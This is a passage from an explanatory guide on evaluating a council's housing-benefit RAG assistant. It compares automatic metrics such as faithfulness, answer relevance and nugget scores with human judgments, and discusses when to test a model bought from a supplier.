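| Question generated from the answer | Similarity to the real question |
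|---|---:|
| Will my housing benefit go down now my son lives with me? | 0.92 |
| How does an adult son at home affect housing benefit? | 0.88 |
| Do I have to tell the council that my son has moved in? | 0.81 |

Answer relevance is the average of these similarities:

(0.92 + 0.88 + 0.81)/3 = 0.87

Ragas' *Response Relevancy* illustrates the idea with the question "Where is France and what is it's capital?" If the answer gives only the location, the questions generated from it will be only about the location, and so less similar to the original.

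The 0.87 doesn't mean that the answer is 87% relevant. In another example on the same page, a direct and correct answer about the date of the first Super Bowl scores only 0.917. The scores also depend on the embedding model. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) compared three embedding models on official Cambodian documents. The top passages from Jina v3 had the highest cosine similarity to the questions (0.759, against 0.704 for BGE-M3), but Jina v3 put the right passage in its top three for only 13.5% of questions, against 28.5% for BGE-M3. The council can compare scores for two versions of its assistant if it uses the same embedding model for both, but it shouldn't borrow a pass mark, such as 0.80, from someone else's project.

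Answer relevance also does not measure accuracy. The answer "No, your housing benefit won't change when your son moves back in" is wrong, but a model could easily reconstruct the resident's question from it. Leaving out the exemptions would probably make little difference to the score either, because the resident didn't ask about them.

AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which is based on the RAGAs prompt, scores an answer 0 if the model labels it noncommittal every time. A reply saying that the guidance doesn't cover the question could therefore get 0, even when the council's officers would mark it as correct. The council should leave such refusals out of the average and mark them separately.

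### Context relevance

Context relevance measures how much of the retrieved text is needed to answer the question. Under the original prompt, a language model must copy out, unchanged, any sentences that could help answer the question, or return a set phrase if there are none.

context relevance = needed sentences / all sentences in the context

In the council's example, three of the 12 sentences are useful. They explain who counts as a non-dependant, how the son's income affects the payment and what the resident must report. The score is 3/12, or 0.25.

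A low score may be a reason to retrieve less, since irrelevant text costs money to process. But like context precision, the score doesn't account for relevant text that the retriever missed.

Counting sentences also works badly for many official documents. A table of deduction rates has no full stops, so the software might treat it as one sentence or as 20. Es and colleagues found context relevance the hardest of the three to measure, because ChatGPT often struggled to pick out the important sentences, especially in longer contexts.

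### The current library

The current library no longer measures context relevance by counting sentences. Ragas' *Nvidia Metrics* explains that a language model now rates the retrieved passages as a whole from 0 to 2, once for each of two prompts. The software halves each rating and averages the results. If the council's passages got a 1 and a 2, the new score would be 0.75, compared with 0.25 under the old method. A council that upgraded the library between two tests could mistake the higher score for a sign of a better retriever.

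The same page describes response groundedness, an alternative to faithfulness that costs less to run and also uses two ratings from 0 to 2. The assistant's answer is partly grounded, so it might get two 1s and a score of 0.50, although its faithfulness is 0.80. The ratings come without explanations, so the council couldn't tell from them that the deadline was the problem.

Other software uses the same names for different calculations. Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations* describes dividing the number of contradicting statements by the total, so a higher score would be worse. Ros and colleagues calculate context relevance as the cosine similarity between the question and the passages. The council should record the formula and the library version with every score. Snyk, a software security company, lists version 0.4.3 from January 2026 as the latest.

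The library now also includes several metrics that need a reference answer. Factual correctness splits both the answer and the reference into claims and combines three counts:

factual correctness = matches/(matches + 0.5 × (extra claims + missing claims))

One version of the officers' reference has four claims, including that some residents are exempt. The assistant's answer leaves out the exemptions but matches the other three. It also adds two claims, the definition of a non-dependant and the deadline. Its factual correctness is 3/(3 + 0.5 × 3), or 0.67.

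The definition is true and possibly helpful, but it lowers the score because the officers' reference doesn't include it. When extra details don't matter, Ispas and colleagues therefore prefer recall, the share of the reference's claims that appear in the answer. Here recall is 0.75. The council may want to report recall and then have an officer check the extra claims for errors.

Noise sensitivity measures how often the assistant repeats material from the retrieved passages that the reference doesn't support, so lower is better. In Ragas' *Noise Sensitivity*, an answer about an Indian insurance company makes three claims, including that the company contributes to the country's financial stability. A retrieved passage supports this claim but the reference doesn't mention it, so the score is 1/3. The metric would catch an outdated £20 deduction if the reference gave £25. But it would also count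 a true detail as an error if the officers had left it out of the reference.

Ragas' *Migration from v0.3 to v0.4* describes two other useful changes. Scores can now come with a written reason, and testers can edit the prompts and add examples from their own field. Ragas says such examples improve accuracy by 10% to 20%, but doesn't cite a study. The council could add an example in which a passage about one benefit doesn't support a claim about another benefit.

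When scoring faithfulness, the library can also check statements with HHEM-2.1-Open, a small free classifier from the company Vectara, instead of a large language model. The council could run this classifier on its own computers, but would still need another model to split the answers into statements.

### Generated test questions

The library can also write test questions from a document collection. Ragas' *Testset Generation for RAG* describes the steps. The software divides the documents into pieces, extracts names and key phrases from each piece, and links pieces that share any of these. It then picks one piece or several linked ones, and a length and style for the question, such as a web search or a chat message. A language model uses these to write the question and a reference answer.

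A single-hop question needs one piece of text to answer, and a multi-hop question needs several. For the council, "What is a non-dependant?" would be single-hop. "My son has moved in and I've just started a part-time job, so what do I need to report?" would be multi-hop if the two rules were in different guides. Questions can also be specific, with a factual answer, or abstract, such as how two rules work together.

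This quickly gives the council hundreds of questions, and they cover documents the officers may have overlooked. But the reference answers come from the same documents as the assistant's answers. If the software writes a question from last year's leaflet, the reference will give last year's rate, and an assistant that repeats it will pass, so an officer has to check the references against the current rules.

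Generated questions may also be too easy. A model that has just read a passage about non-dependants is likely to use that word, whereas a resident writes "my son". Because this method starts each question from a document, it also produces no questions that the documents can't answer. The council needs to add those from real enquiries.

*GRADE* (Lee, Kwon and Jin) rates the difficulty of generated questions by how many steps of reasoning each one needs and how far its meaning is from that of the supporting text. The council could use these ratings to check whether its assistant fails mainly on long chains of rules or on unfamiliar wording.

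### ARES

In *ARES*, Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023) criticise RAGAs for using the same handwritten prompts for every subject and giving no guarantee of accuracy. ARES trains its own judges on the user's documents, then corrects their scores using a small set of at least 150 items labelled by people. It also needs about five example questions with answers.

ARES first has a language model write questions and answers from the documents. It then drops any question for which a search doesn't return the original passage as the top result. This removes many badly written questions, but it also removes the questions whose passages are hardest to find, so the remaining set would be a poor test of a retriever.

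The judges also need bad examples. Some are easy to recognise, such as a passage or answer taken from elsewhere in the collection. Others are harder, such as an irrelevant passage from the right document or an answer that a model wrote to contradict the correct answer. For the council, an easy example might pair the question about the son with a passage on appeals, while a hard one might pair it with another passage from "Other adults in your home".

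ARES uses these examples to train three small models, which judge context relevance, answer faithfulness and answer relevance. Each model returns only a yes or a no, so an ARES faithfulness score of 80% means that about 80% of the answers were entirely faithful. RAGAs gives the assistant's reply about the son 0.80 for faithfulness, but ARES should fail it because of the deadline.

The judges then grade the answers from the system under test, and ARES corrects the result with prediction-powered inference, the method that gave the council its best estimate of the assistant's pass rate. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested real systems, the 95% intervals averaged 7.4 points wide for context relevance and 6.1 points for answer relevance. RAGAs doesn't provide an interval, so the council would have to calculate one for the average score from the spread of scores across questions. That interval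 would not account for the judge's mistakes.

ARES uses the same human labels both to decide when to stop training its judges and to correct their scores. This could make the judges look slightly more accurate than they are on new answers, so a cautious council would use separate labels for each.

The method takes more work than RAGAs. Training the original models and writing the questions took several hours and required graphics processors with about 32 GB of memory. Specialised subjects also need experts to label the answers. Judges trained on English questions ranked systems poorly in other languages, so the council would have to train new ones to test its assistant in Somali. The effort makes most sense for an organisation that plans to compare many versions of a system on the same subject.

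### RAGChecker

RAGChecker (Ru, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) needs a reference answer for every question, which it uses to work out where each error came from. One model extracts the claims from the answer and the reference. A checking model then tests the answer's claims against the reference and the passages, and the reference's claims against the answer and the passages.

The council's example gives these scores:

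| Metric | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| Precision | Answer claims that the reference supports / all answer claims | 3/5 |
| Recall | Reference claims that appear in the answer / all reference claims | 3/4 |
| Claim recall | Reference claims that the passages support / all reference claims | 3/4 |
| Context utilisation | Reference claims in both the passages and the answer / reference claims in the passages | 3/3 |
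| Noise sensitivity | Answer claims in the passages but not the reference / all answer claims | 1/5 |
| Hallucination | Answer claims in neither the passages nor the reference / all answer claims | 1/5 |
| Self-knowledge | Answer claims in the reference but not the passages / all answer claims | 0/5 |

The assistant left out the exemptions because the retriever missed the passage on them. Its context utilisation is perfect, which means it used every relevant claim it received. The council should therefore improve its search before paying for a better model.

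The deadline counts as a hallucination because neither the passages nor the reference mentions it. If the officers added the one-month rule to their reference, the same claim would count as self-knowledge, a correct fact that the model supplied from its training. Faithfulness would be 0.80 in both cases.

RAGChecker evaluates individual claims, so it has the same problem as RAGAs with splitting text into claims. It also counts true details that are missing from the reference as errors.

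### How far faithfulness is from truth

Ru and colleagues used RAGChecker on eight RAG systems, with 4,162 questions from ten subject areas. Faithfulness ranged from 88% to 96%, but precision was only 52% to 62%. Their figures for the most faithful system, which combined the E5-Mistral retriever with Llama 3 70B, show what happened to a typical 100 claims:

| | In the passages | Not in the passages | Total |
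|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Reference supports the claim** | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| **Reference doesn't support it** | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| **Total** | 96 | 4 | 100 |

A tester who measured only faithfulness would have questioned four claims, one of which was right, and missed 36 others that the reference didn't support. Those 36 were not all false, since a reference can leave out true details. In six of the ten subject areas, GPT-4 had also expanded short reference answers into longer ones. Even so, the gap is too large for the council to treat 96% faithfulness as 96% accuracy.

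Poor retrieval can widen the gap between faithfulness and factual correctness. The five models that Ros and colleagues compared all used the same retriever, which found the right passage for only 28.5% of questions, so they often had to write from the wrong text. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest faithfulness, at 0.859, but its factual correctness was only 0.303. Qwen3-8B had the highest factual correctness, at 0.380, with a faithfulness of 0.780. A council choosing between these two models on faithfulness alone would have picked the less accurate one.

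Tuning a system to be more faithful can also make it produce more wrong claims. Ru and colleagues tried a prompt that asked for faithfulness, better use of the context and less sensitivity to irrelevant material. Faithfulness rose from 92.2% to 93.6%, and context utilisation from 59.2% to 63.7%. But noise sensitivity worsened from 35.4% to 38.1%, because the models copied more material that the reference didn't support.

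The council's engineers can use faithfulness for quick feedback on any question, including ones without a reference. When a change raises faithfulness, they should rerun the officers' 95 tuning questions before keeping it, to check that the answers also match the references better.

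## How well RAG metrics agree with human judges

An automatic score is useful to the council only if it leads to roughly the same decisions as its officers' judgment. Tweag (2025), a software consultancy, points out that a few lines of code can produce scores between 0 and 1, but that users still need to check that the metrics work on their own data. Researchers check metrics by having people judge the same answers. Their results range from 95% agreement to a correlation close to zero, largely because they asked people to judge different things.

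### Choosing the better of two answers

In 2023, Es and colleagues tested RAGAs on WikiEval, a dataset they built from 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT had not learned about these events in training. It wrote a question from each page's introduction and answered it using the same text. The researchers then made a worse alternative for each metric:

- For faithfulness, ChatGPT answered again without seeing the page.
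- For answer relevance, the prompt asked ChatGPT for an incomplete answer.
- For context relevance, the researchers padded the introduction with sentences from other pages that linked to it.

Two annotators chose the better item in each pair. The researchers counted how often RAGAs gave that item the higher score and compared this with two simpler ways of using ChatGPT as a judge.

| | RAGAs | ChatGPT scores each from 0 to 10 | ChatGPT picks the better one |
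|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Faithfulness** | 95% | 72% | 54% |
| **Answer relevance** | 78% | 52% | 40% |
| **Context relevance** | 70% | 63% | 52% |

Guessing would match the annotators on about 50% of pairs, so RAGAs' step-by-step method helped. The annotators agreed with each other on about 95% of pairs for faithfulness and context relevance, and 90% for answer relevance.

The faithfulness pairs were easy to judge because one answer came from a model given the page and the other from a model with no information about the event. Es and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on answer relevance largely to differences between answers that were often very subtle. The council's engineers will usually compare two versions of the assistant that both have the guidance, so the differences will be more like these. The sample was also small, at 50 pairs, and the 95% interval for answer relevance runs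 from about 66% to 90%.

Comparing two answers also tests only which one scores higher. A metric that gave 0.41 to every good answer and 0.40 to every bad one would agree with human judges 100% of the time, so the WikiEval result doesn't justify a pass mark.

### Finding the unsupported statements

A harder test compares automatic and human verdicts on each statement. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, ran this test on their own implementation of four RAGAs metrics in the programming language R. They asked 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media in education, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Two people independently judged the same passages and statements as the automatic judge, GPT-4o mini.

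The results for faithfulness look good until one corrects for chance:

| | Statements | Agreement between the two people | Their kappa | Agreement between metric and people | Its kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Anatomy** | 131 | 95.4% | 0.60 | 90.1% | 0.26 |
| **Social media** | 175 | 95.4% | 0.62 | 93.1% | −0.01 |
| **Alice** | 77 | 96.1% | 0.75 | 90.3% | 0.30 |

Nearly all the statements were supported. Judging from the figures for the social media document, the two people marked about 6% of its statements as unsupported. A program that marked every statement as supported would have agreed with them about 94% of the time, slightly more often than the metric did.

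Rehman and colleagues call the agreement very strong, based partly on Gwet's AC1 values between 0.89 and 0.93. AC1 stays close to raw agreement when one label dominates, and it is a reasonable way to describe how often two judges give the same label. But the council would use the metric to catch the few statements that its documents don't support, and the metric and the human judges seldom agreed on those.

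The metric also gave scores that were too low. For context recall on *Alice*, it checked whether the retrieved passages supported 30 statements from the reference answers. It rejected five, and the agreement figures imply that both people had accepted all five. It also accepted the only statement that either person had rejected. A council that trusted this score would have looked for faults in a retriever that was working.

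The judge did better at deciding which retrieved passages were useful. Useful and useless passages were both common, so chance agreement was lower, and kappa was between 0.59 and 0.72. The study's main weakness is that it contained too few failures to establish how well the metric detects them, because every question was answerable and the systems mostly worked. GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers it judged, and a stronger judge might do better.

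Some wrong verdicts come from the way the software splits up answers. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) changed the RAGAs library to save every intermediate step. One answer correctly stated, in a single sentence, that one telecom feature was a prerequisite for another. The judge split it into several statements, rejected them all for different reasons, and gave the answer a faithfulness score of 0. In two other examples, the system replied that it had found no answer, and one reply scored 0 while the other scored 1. The council's assistant should often reply that the guidance doesn't cover a question, so its engineers would see similar arbitrary swings in the scores.

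### Predicting whether an answer is right

A faithful answer can still be wrong, so researchers have also tested whether RAG metrics predict correctness. Roychowdhury and colleagues at the telecom company Ericsson compared RAGAs scores with experts' judgments of whether answers were correct. They used 715 test questions about technical standards and three versions of Mistral 7B, a small model. The ranges below cover the three versions.

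| Metric | Share correct when the score was above 0.7 | Share wrong when the score was below 0.3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Faithfulness** | 74–79% | 70–75% |
| **Factual correctness** | 87–96% | 72–79% |
| **Both together** | 87–97% | 84–89% |

The factual correctness metric was better at identifying correct answers because it compares them with a reference. Of the answers with very low faithfulness scores, 25% to 30% were correct, so the council's engineers would waste time on good answers if they treated every such score as a failure. In some of these cases, the retriever probably found the wrong passage and the model answered correctly from its training data. The low score was then accurate, because faithfulness measures whether the retrieved text supports the answer, not whether the answer is correct.

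It was also common for wrong answers to score well on faithfulness. In one set-up, answers based on the wrong passage had an average faithfulness of 0.71, compared with 0.91 when the passage was right, while factual correctness fell from 0.77 to 0.24.

Roychowdhury and colleagues recommend against relying on answer relevance or context relevance. With the same answering model and correct passages, average answer relevance ranged from 0.55 to 0.90 depending on the embedding model. Context relevance depended heavily on passage length. They base this advice on the scores and on reading the intermediate steps, because the published comparison with expert verdicts covers only faithfulness and factual correctness. That comparison also leaves out scores between 0.3 and 0.7, where a metric's result is likely to be least certain. Each model received only one passage per question, so the results may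 differ for an assistant that gets five.

*Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) describes how the telecom company Orange tested a wider range of metrics on its own business documents. Employees wrote 96 questions in French from a collection of 479 documents, which didn't contain the answers to 15 of the questions. A RAG system using GPT-3.5 answered all 96, and two employees rated each answer from 1 (off-topic) to 5 (correct, relevant and with the right amount of detail). A wrong answer got 2, while an unnecessary "I don't know" got 3, which seems sensible for a service where a wrong answer does more harm than a refusal.

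The study measures agreement with Pearson's correlation (r), which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The two employees' ratings had a correlation of 0.85, which is roughly the highest correlation to expect from any metric.

Brabant compared these ratings with metrics from four software libraries: Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik. The four metrics for faithfulness or hallucination correlated only weakly with the ratings, as expected, since they don't use the reference answer. RAGChecker's metrics, which do use it, correlated very strongly, especially recall. METEOR, an older score based largely on matching words, did surprisingly well, though some people consider it obsolete. The council could include a cheap score like this in its own comparison before paying for thousands of calls to a language model.

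The correlation between recall and answer quality also depended heavily on how Orange counted retrieved text. It was only 0.05 for document-level recall, compared with 0.35 for word-level recall. Some of Orange's documents had thousands of words, while the marked evidence had at most 202, so a system could easily retrieve the right document but miss the evidence in it. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the 0.35 correlation is roughly 0.15 to 0.5.

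Mismatched text lengths also made some of Ragas's retrieval metrics that don't use a language model unreliable. These metrics count the character changes needed to turn one text into another, so if the marked evidence is one word and the retrieved passage is 200 words, the two are scored as very different even when the passage contains the word.

### How question difficulty can create a correlation

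In Orange's results, RAGChecker's claim recall had a correlation of close to 0.7 with ratings of the system's answers, twice that of word-level recall. This looked suspiciously high because claim recall uses only the reference answer and the retrieved passages, not the answer being rated. Brabant doubts that retrieval quality alone can explain the correlation and suggests that the metric may partly measure how easy each question is.

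Suppose a metric measured only the difficulty of the question and ignored the assistant's answer. The council tries it on two versions of its assistant, and an officer rates the answers from 1 to 5:

| Question | Metric, either version | Officer, version 1 | Officer, version 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| What is housing benefit? | 0.95 | 5 | 4 |
| How do I report a new job? | 0.80 | 4 | 3 |
| My son has moved back in, does my housing benefit change? | 0.60 | 3 | 2 |
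| I have irregular wages and a lodger, what will I get? | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |

For each version, the correlation between the metric's scores and the officer's is above 0.99. But version 1 is a full point better on every question, and the metric gives both versions the same score, so it would be useless for the council's decision.

Brabant tested only one RAG system, so the study can't distinguish a metric that detects good answers from one that detects easy questions. Brabant therefore recommends testing at least two systems, chosen to resemble the ones that the metric will later compare. Testers can then compare answers to the same question, so its difficulty doesn't affect the comparison. WikiEval already used such pairs, but its worse answers were too easy to spot.

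A weak correlation is easier to interpret, because it can rule out a metric for a particular purpose. Testers should still check that their sample includes both good and bad answers. If the officers gave nearly every answer a 5, any metric would have little variation to predict.

In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, Roig (2025) argues against language models as judges using a reported correlation of 0.55 between RAGAs and people, citing a 2024 blog post from the company Beatrust. Roig calls the figure a "harmonic mean" in the text but a human correlation in a table. A harmonic mean is a kind of average, and without knowing which numbers were averaged, readers can't tell how closely RAGAs matched people's ratings. The paper also doesn't give the number of questions or the metrics involved, so the figure is too poorly documented for the council to use.

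### Nuggets and citations at TREC

The largest comparisons of RAG metrics with human judges come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has run for more than 30 years. Research groups run their systems on the same questions and documents, and NIST's trained assessors judge the results. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a round with more than 150 submissions. A language model wrote the round's 105 long questions by combining clusters of shorter ones. Each question covered several topics, such as how sport affects society, how athletes are paid and how new equipment changes the game. Answers could have up to 400 words, and each sentence was supposed to cite passages from a large collection of web pages.

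TREC scores the content of an answer with nuggets, which are short facts that a good answer might contain. Assessors first used nuggets in 2003. In the most careful version of the 2025 process, people judged which documents were relevant and several language models drafted nuggets from them. Assessors then rewrote, split or reclassified the drafts. They labelled a nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it was only useful. Finally, they read each answer and decided whether it contained each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is:

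strict vital score = vital nuggets fully contained in the answer / all vital nuggets

The council's officers could list four "vital" nuggets for the question about the son: the payment could fall, the amount depends on the son's income, the resident must report the change, and some residents are exempt. They could mark the meaning of "non-dependant" as "okay". The assistant's earlier answer left out the exemptions, so it would score 0.75. Unlike factual correctness, this score doesn't penalise true details missing from the officers' list. It doesn't penalise false details either, so those need a separate check.

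TREC also divides each question into smaller topics and counts a topic as covered if the answer fully contains at least one of its nuggets. On the 22 questions that assessors marked by hand, the best system's answers covered 70% of topics but contained only 39% of the vital nuggets. An answer can therefore score well on topic coverage while omitting most of the information a resident needs.

The second check is whether the cited passages support the answer. Assessors give each cited sentence 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. A sentence without a citation gets 0. Two scores use these marks:

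citation precision = total support / number of citations checked

citation recall = total support / number of sentences in the answer

Upadhyay and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence answer. One passage partly supports the first sentence, another fully supports the second, and the third has no citation. Precision is averaged over the two cited sentences, giving (0.5 + 1)/2, or 0.75, and recall is averaged over all three, giving (0.5 + 1)/3, or 0.5. The council needs both measures because an assistant that cited a source only for its safest sentence could have perfect precision even though the rest of its answer was impossible to check. The assessors judged only the first citation for each sentence, so a sentence could score lower even if its second citation fully supported it.

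### Good rankings of systems, weaker rankings of answers

TREC's organisers want to know whether a language model can replace the assessors. They compare the order in which people and the automatic method rank the systems, using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite orders)/all pairs

Without ties, a tau of 1 means the two orders are identical, and a tau of 0 means half of the pairs are reversed. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the 2024 round, based on 45 submissions and 56 questions. When language models did every step of the evaluation, tau was between 0.73 and 0.90 for systems ranked across all questions. When the researchers ranked the systems separately on each question, the average tau was only 0.36 to 0.54.

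Agreement improved when people edited the nuggets and a language model only matched them to the answers. On the strict vital score, the average tau for single questions rose from 0.49 to 0.66. That means the scores put two answers to the same question in the same order as the assessors did about 83% of the time, up from about 75%. Pradeep and colleagues still consider the fully automatic method inadequate for investigating individual answers.

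The assessors took about two and a half hours per question to write nuggets by hand, and about one hour to edit a machine's draft. The council's questions are much simpler, and its officers have already written rubrics that could serve as nuggets. The officers could keep control of this list and let a language model do the repetitive matching.

Upadhyay and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that automatic scores closely matched the assessors' ranking of whole systems but were less consistent with their judgments on individual questions. The same was true when the open model GPT-OSS 120B judged citation support.

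Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose version 2 of the assistant is 0.05 better than version 1 on every question, and the metric measures this improvement with a random error that has a standard deviation of 0.3. On a single question, version 2 scores higher only about 57% of the time. Over 400 questions, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.3/sqrt(400), or 0.015, and version 2 has the higher average score more than 99.9% of the time.

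Averaging doesn't remove a judge's bias towards one version. TREC's systems are also easier to rank than two similar versions of one assistant. In 2025, assessors gave them strict vital scores ranging from 0.06 to 0.39, so the scores of many pairs of systems were far apart.

A metric can rank systems well and still score them all too high. In 2025, assessors matched nuggets to answers by hand for 20 submissions. When a language model matched the same edited nuggets, the strict vital score was between 3 and 16 points higher for all 20. The year before, Pradeep and colleagues had found the language model stricter than the assessors. The council could use such a score to compare two versions of the assistant, but shouldn't tell councillors that it includes 50% of the essential facts unless officers have checked the figure.

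### Validating a metric on the council's own data

These studies suggest a procedure that the council could complete in a week or two:

1. **Choose the decision.** The council might want to pick the better of two versions, find bad answers for officers to read, or report a pass rate. A metric can be good enough for one of these and not for another.
2. **Define the matching human judgment.** To validate faithfulness, officers should see the retrieved passages and mark whether they support each statement. To validate a measure of correctness, they should use their reference answers and the current rules.
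3. **Collect answers from at least two versions.** Both versions should answer the same questions, including some that the documents can't answer. They should differ about as much as the versions that the council expects to compare later.
4. **Have two officers mark the answers separately.** They shouldn't know which version wrote an answer or what score it got. If they often disagree, the council needs a clearer rubric before it can test any metric.
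5. **Run the metric and save every step.** For faithfulness, this means the extracted statements, the verdicts and the reasons.
6. **Compare the results in the form the decision needs.** To choose a version, the council compares answers to the same question. To find bad answers, it counts how many the metric catches and how many good ones it flags.

Suppose the council does this with 100 questions and two versions. At three minutes per answer, two officers each spend ten hours marking. They judge version 2 better on 36 questions, version 1 better on 14, and the two equally good on 50.

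On the 50 questions with a clear winner, the metric gives the higher score to the officers' choice 33 times, or 66%, with a margin of error of about 13 points. This is probably better than guessing. The metric agrees with the officers on 26 of the 36 questions where they preferred version 2, and on 7 of the 14 where they preferred version 1. It puts version 2 ahead on 33 questions and version 1 ahead on 17, so it picks the right version overall even though it is often wrong on individual questions.

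The officers should also look at the 50 questions on which they saw no difference. On those questions, the metric's average scores for the two versions should be about the same. If version 2 scores much higher, the metric may be rewarding something the officers don't value, such as longer answers.

One correct ranking could be luck, since a random guess would be right half the time. If the council has kept older versions of its assistant, it can add them to the test. Five versions would give ten pairs to rank, though the pairs overlap and so provide less evidence than ten separate tests.

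To test whether the metric finds bad answers, the council needs a sample with plenty of them. It can add failures from earlier versions or red-team tests, or plant errors by changing a figure or removing a condition. It should report results for planted errors separately, because artificial failures can be easy to spot, as WikiEval's degraded answers showed. The council can't use the share of bad answers in this enriched sample to estimate how often the assistant fails.

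The council may want to try several metrics, as Orange did. As with prompts, it should use its tuning questions to choose one and different questions to confirm the result. When the metric and the officers disagree, someone should read the saved steps. The metric may have split a sentence badly, the judge may have misread a passage, or the officers may have made a mistake.

If the metric ranks versions well but often scores single answers wrongly, engineers can use its averages to decide which changes to examine further, while officers continue to mark the answers that decide a release. If it flags most bad answers but also many good ones, officers can read the flagged answers first. The council should repeat a smaller version of the test whenever it changes the judge, the library or the kind of documents in its collection.

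## When to test a model bought from a third party

The tests described so far would take the council's officers several weeks, and the supplier has already tested its model. Before repeating any of the supplier's tests, the council should find out which of the results apply to a housing benefit assistant, and when its own tests could still change what it buys or launches.

### What a buyer can see

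A buyer can usually read the supplier's report on the model, look up the model's public benchmark scores and find some outside evaluations. It can also query the model through the supplier's interface. But it seldom sees the training data or the full records of the supplier's tests, so it often has to run its own tests to check a claimed result.

In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires federal agencies to ask anyone selling them a language model for an acceptable use policy, a summary document or "card", user guides and a way to send feedback. The card often covers how the developer trained the model, its known risks and its benchmark scores. An agency can ask for more if its planned use calls for it, such as the methods and results of bias tests or the kinds of output that the filters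 block. OMB advises against demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

The memo's main purpose is to check that models are truthful and ideologically neutral, as a 2025 executive order requires. But the council could ask for the same documents and use them to compare suppliers on other grounds.

Many public bodies buy a model through a reseller or as part of a larger software package. OMB warns that these buyers may get less information, because they depend on the model developer's willingness to cooperate. The reseller may also have added its own instructions, filters or training. The council should ask what has changed, because the developer's published results may not describe the product on sale.

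Governments test some models before release, but buyers may never see the results. In the United States, a small Commerce Department division does this testing. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) identifies it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The division has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) had described reports in June of an order to stop publishing on what leading models can do.

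The rules for this testing are also secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement. The council therefore can't assume that a model passed just because no one has published a warning. Even a published report on a model's most dangerous abilities would probably reveal little about the quality of its benefits advice.

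### Which results carry over

A supplier's result is most useful when the council will run the same version of the model, with the same settings and filters, on a similar task. Some of the evidence passes this test better than the rest:

| Supplier's evidence | What the council can conclude | What it still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Input limits, supported languages, price | These should hold for the same version from the same provider | How good the answers are in residents' languages |
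| A high benchmark score | The model is worth shortlisting | Accuracy on housing benefit questions |
| A low benchmark score | The model may have a real weakness | A few of the failed answers, in case the marking was wrong |
| Attacks on the model alone | How easily the bare model misbehaves | Attacks on the whole assistant, including hidden instructions in documents |
| Refusal rates with the supplier's filters | Very little if the council will use other filters | Attacks stopped and harmless questions refused, with its own filters |
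| Faithfulness on another document collection | Very little | Retrieval and answers with its own documents |

An outside evaluation has the same limits, though the evaluator has less reason than the supplier to publish only flattering results.

*Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, by the Singaporean non-profit AI Verify Foundation, gives two reasons why tests of models are necessary but not enough. The first is context, since a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented facts than an internal help desk. The second is complexity, because each connection to an organisation's own data and software can fail.

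### Four points at which a test can change a decision

While the council is drawing up its shortlist, it can use a small test to rule out a supplier. Public scores and a few dozen of the officers' questions should be enough to find a model that can't follow the guidance. OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (M-25-22, 2025) encourages federal agencies to seek demonstrations at this stage, in conditions close to real use. The council should bring its own questions to a demonstration, because a salesperson will choose ones that the product answers well.

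The second time to test is just before the council signs the contract, when it can still walk away at no cost and the supplier has the most reason to agree to its terms. The 400-question comparison of models A and B should happen then. M-25-22 requires federal agencies to test proposed products at this stage as far as practicable, and to consider building a test environment on their own networks.

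The assistant is finished only once the council has added its documents, search, instructions and filters. A test at this third point can find an outdated leaflet or a badly split page, which no earlier test of the model could have found. The council can then repair the assistant, delay the launch or abandon the project, though abandoning it is expensive if the contract has no exit clause.

The fourth time to test is whenever the supplier changes the model. The council then has to decide whether to accept the new version, adjust its own instructions or go back to the old version.

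### What a test is worth

Suppose a good assistant would be worth £200,000 to the council and its residents, while a bad one would cost them £500,000, including benefits residents lose through wrong answers. A £20,000 test catches 80% of bad systems but wrongly fails 10% of good ones. Based on similar purchases, the council thinks there is a 30% chance the system is bad.

If it buys without testing, its expected result is:

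0.7 × £200,000 − 0.3 × £500,000 = −£10,000

Not buying gives a result of zero, so without a test the council should not buy. If it tests the system and buys only after a pass, it gets the benefit of 90% of good systems and the cost of 20% of bad ones:

0.7 × 0.9 × £200,000 − 0.3 × 0.2 × £500,000 − £20,000 = £76,000

The test raises the expected result from zero to £76,000.

Now suppose the chance of a bad system is only 2%. Buying without a test has an expected result of £186,000. A failed test would raise the chance that the system is bad to 14%, but buying it would still have an expected result of about £102,000. The council would buy the system whatever the test found, so the £20,000 spent on the test would be wasted.

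| Chance of a bad system | Best result without a test | Best result after paying for the test | Gain from testing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | £186,000 | £166,000 | −£20,000 |
| 10% | £130,000 | £132,000 | £2,000 |
| 30% | £0 | £76,000 | £76,000 |
| 50% | £0 | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| 70% | £0 | −£20,000 | −£20,000 |

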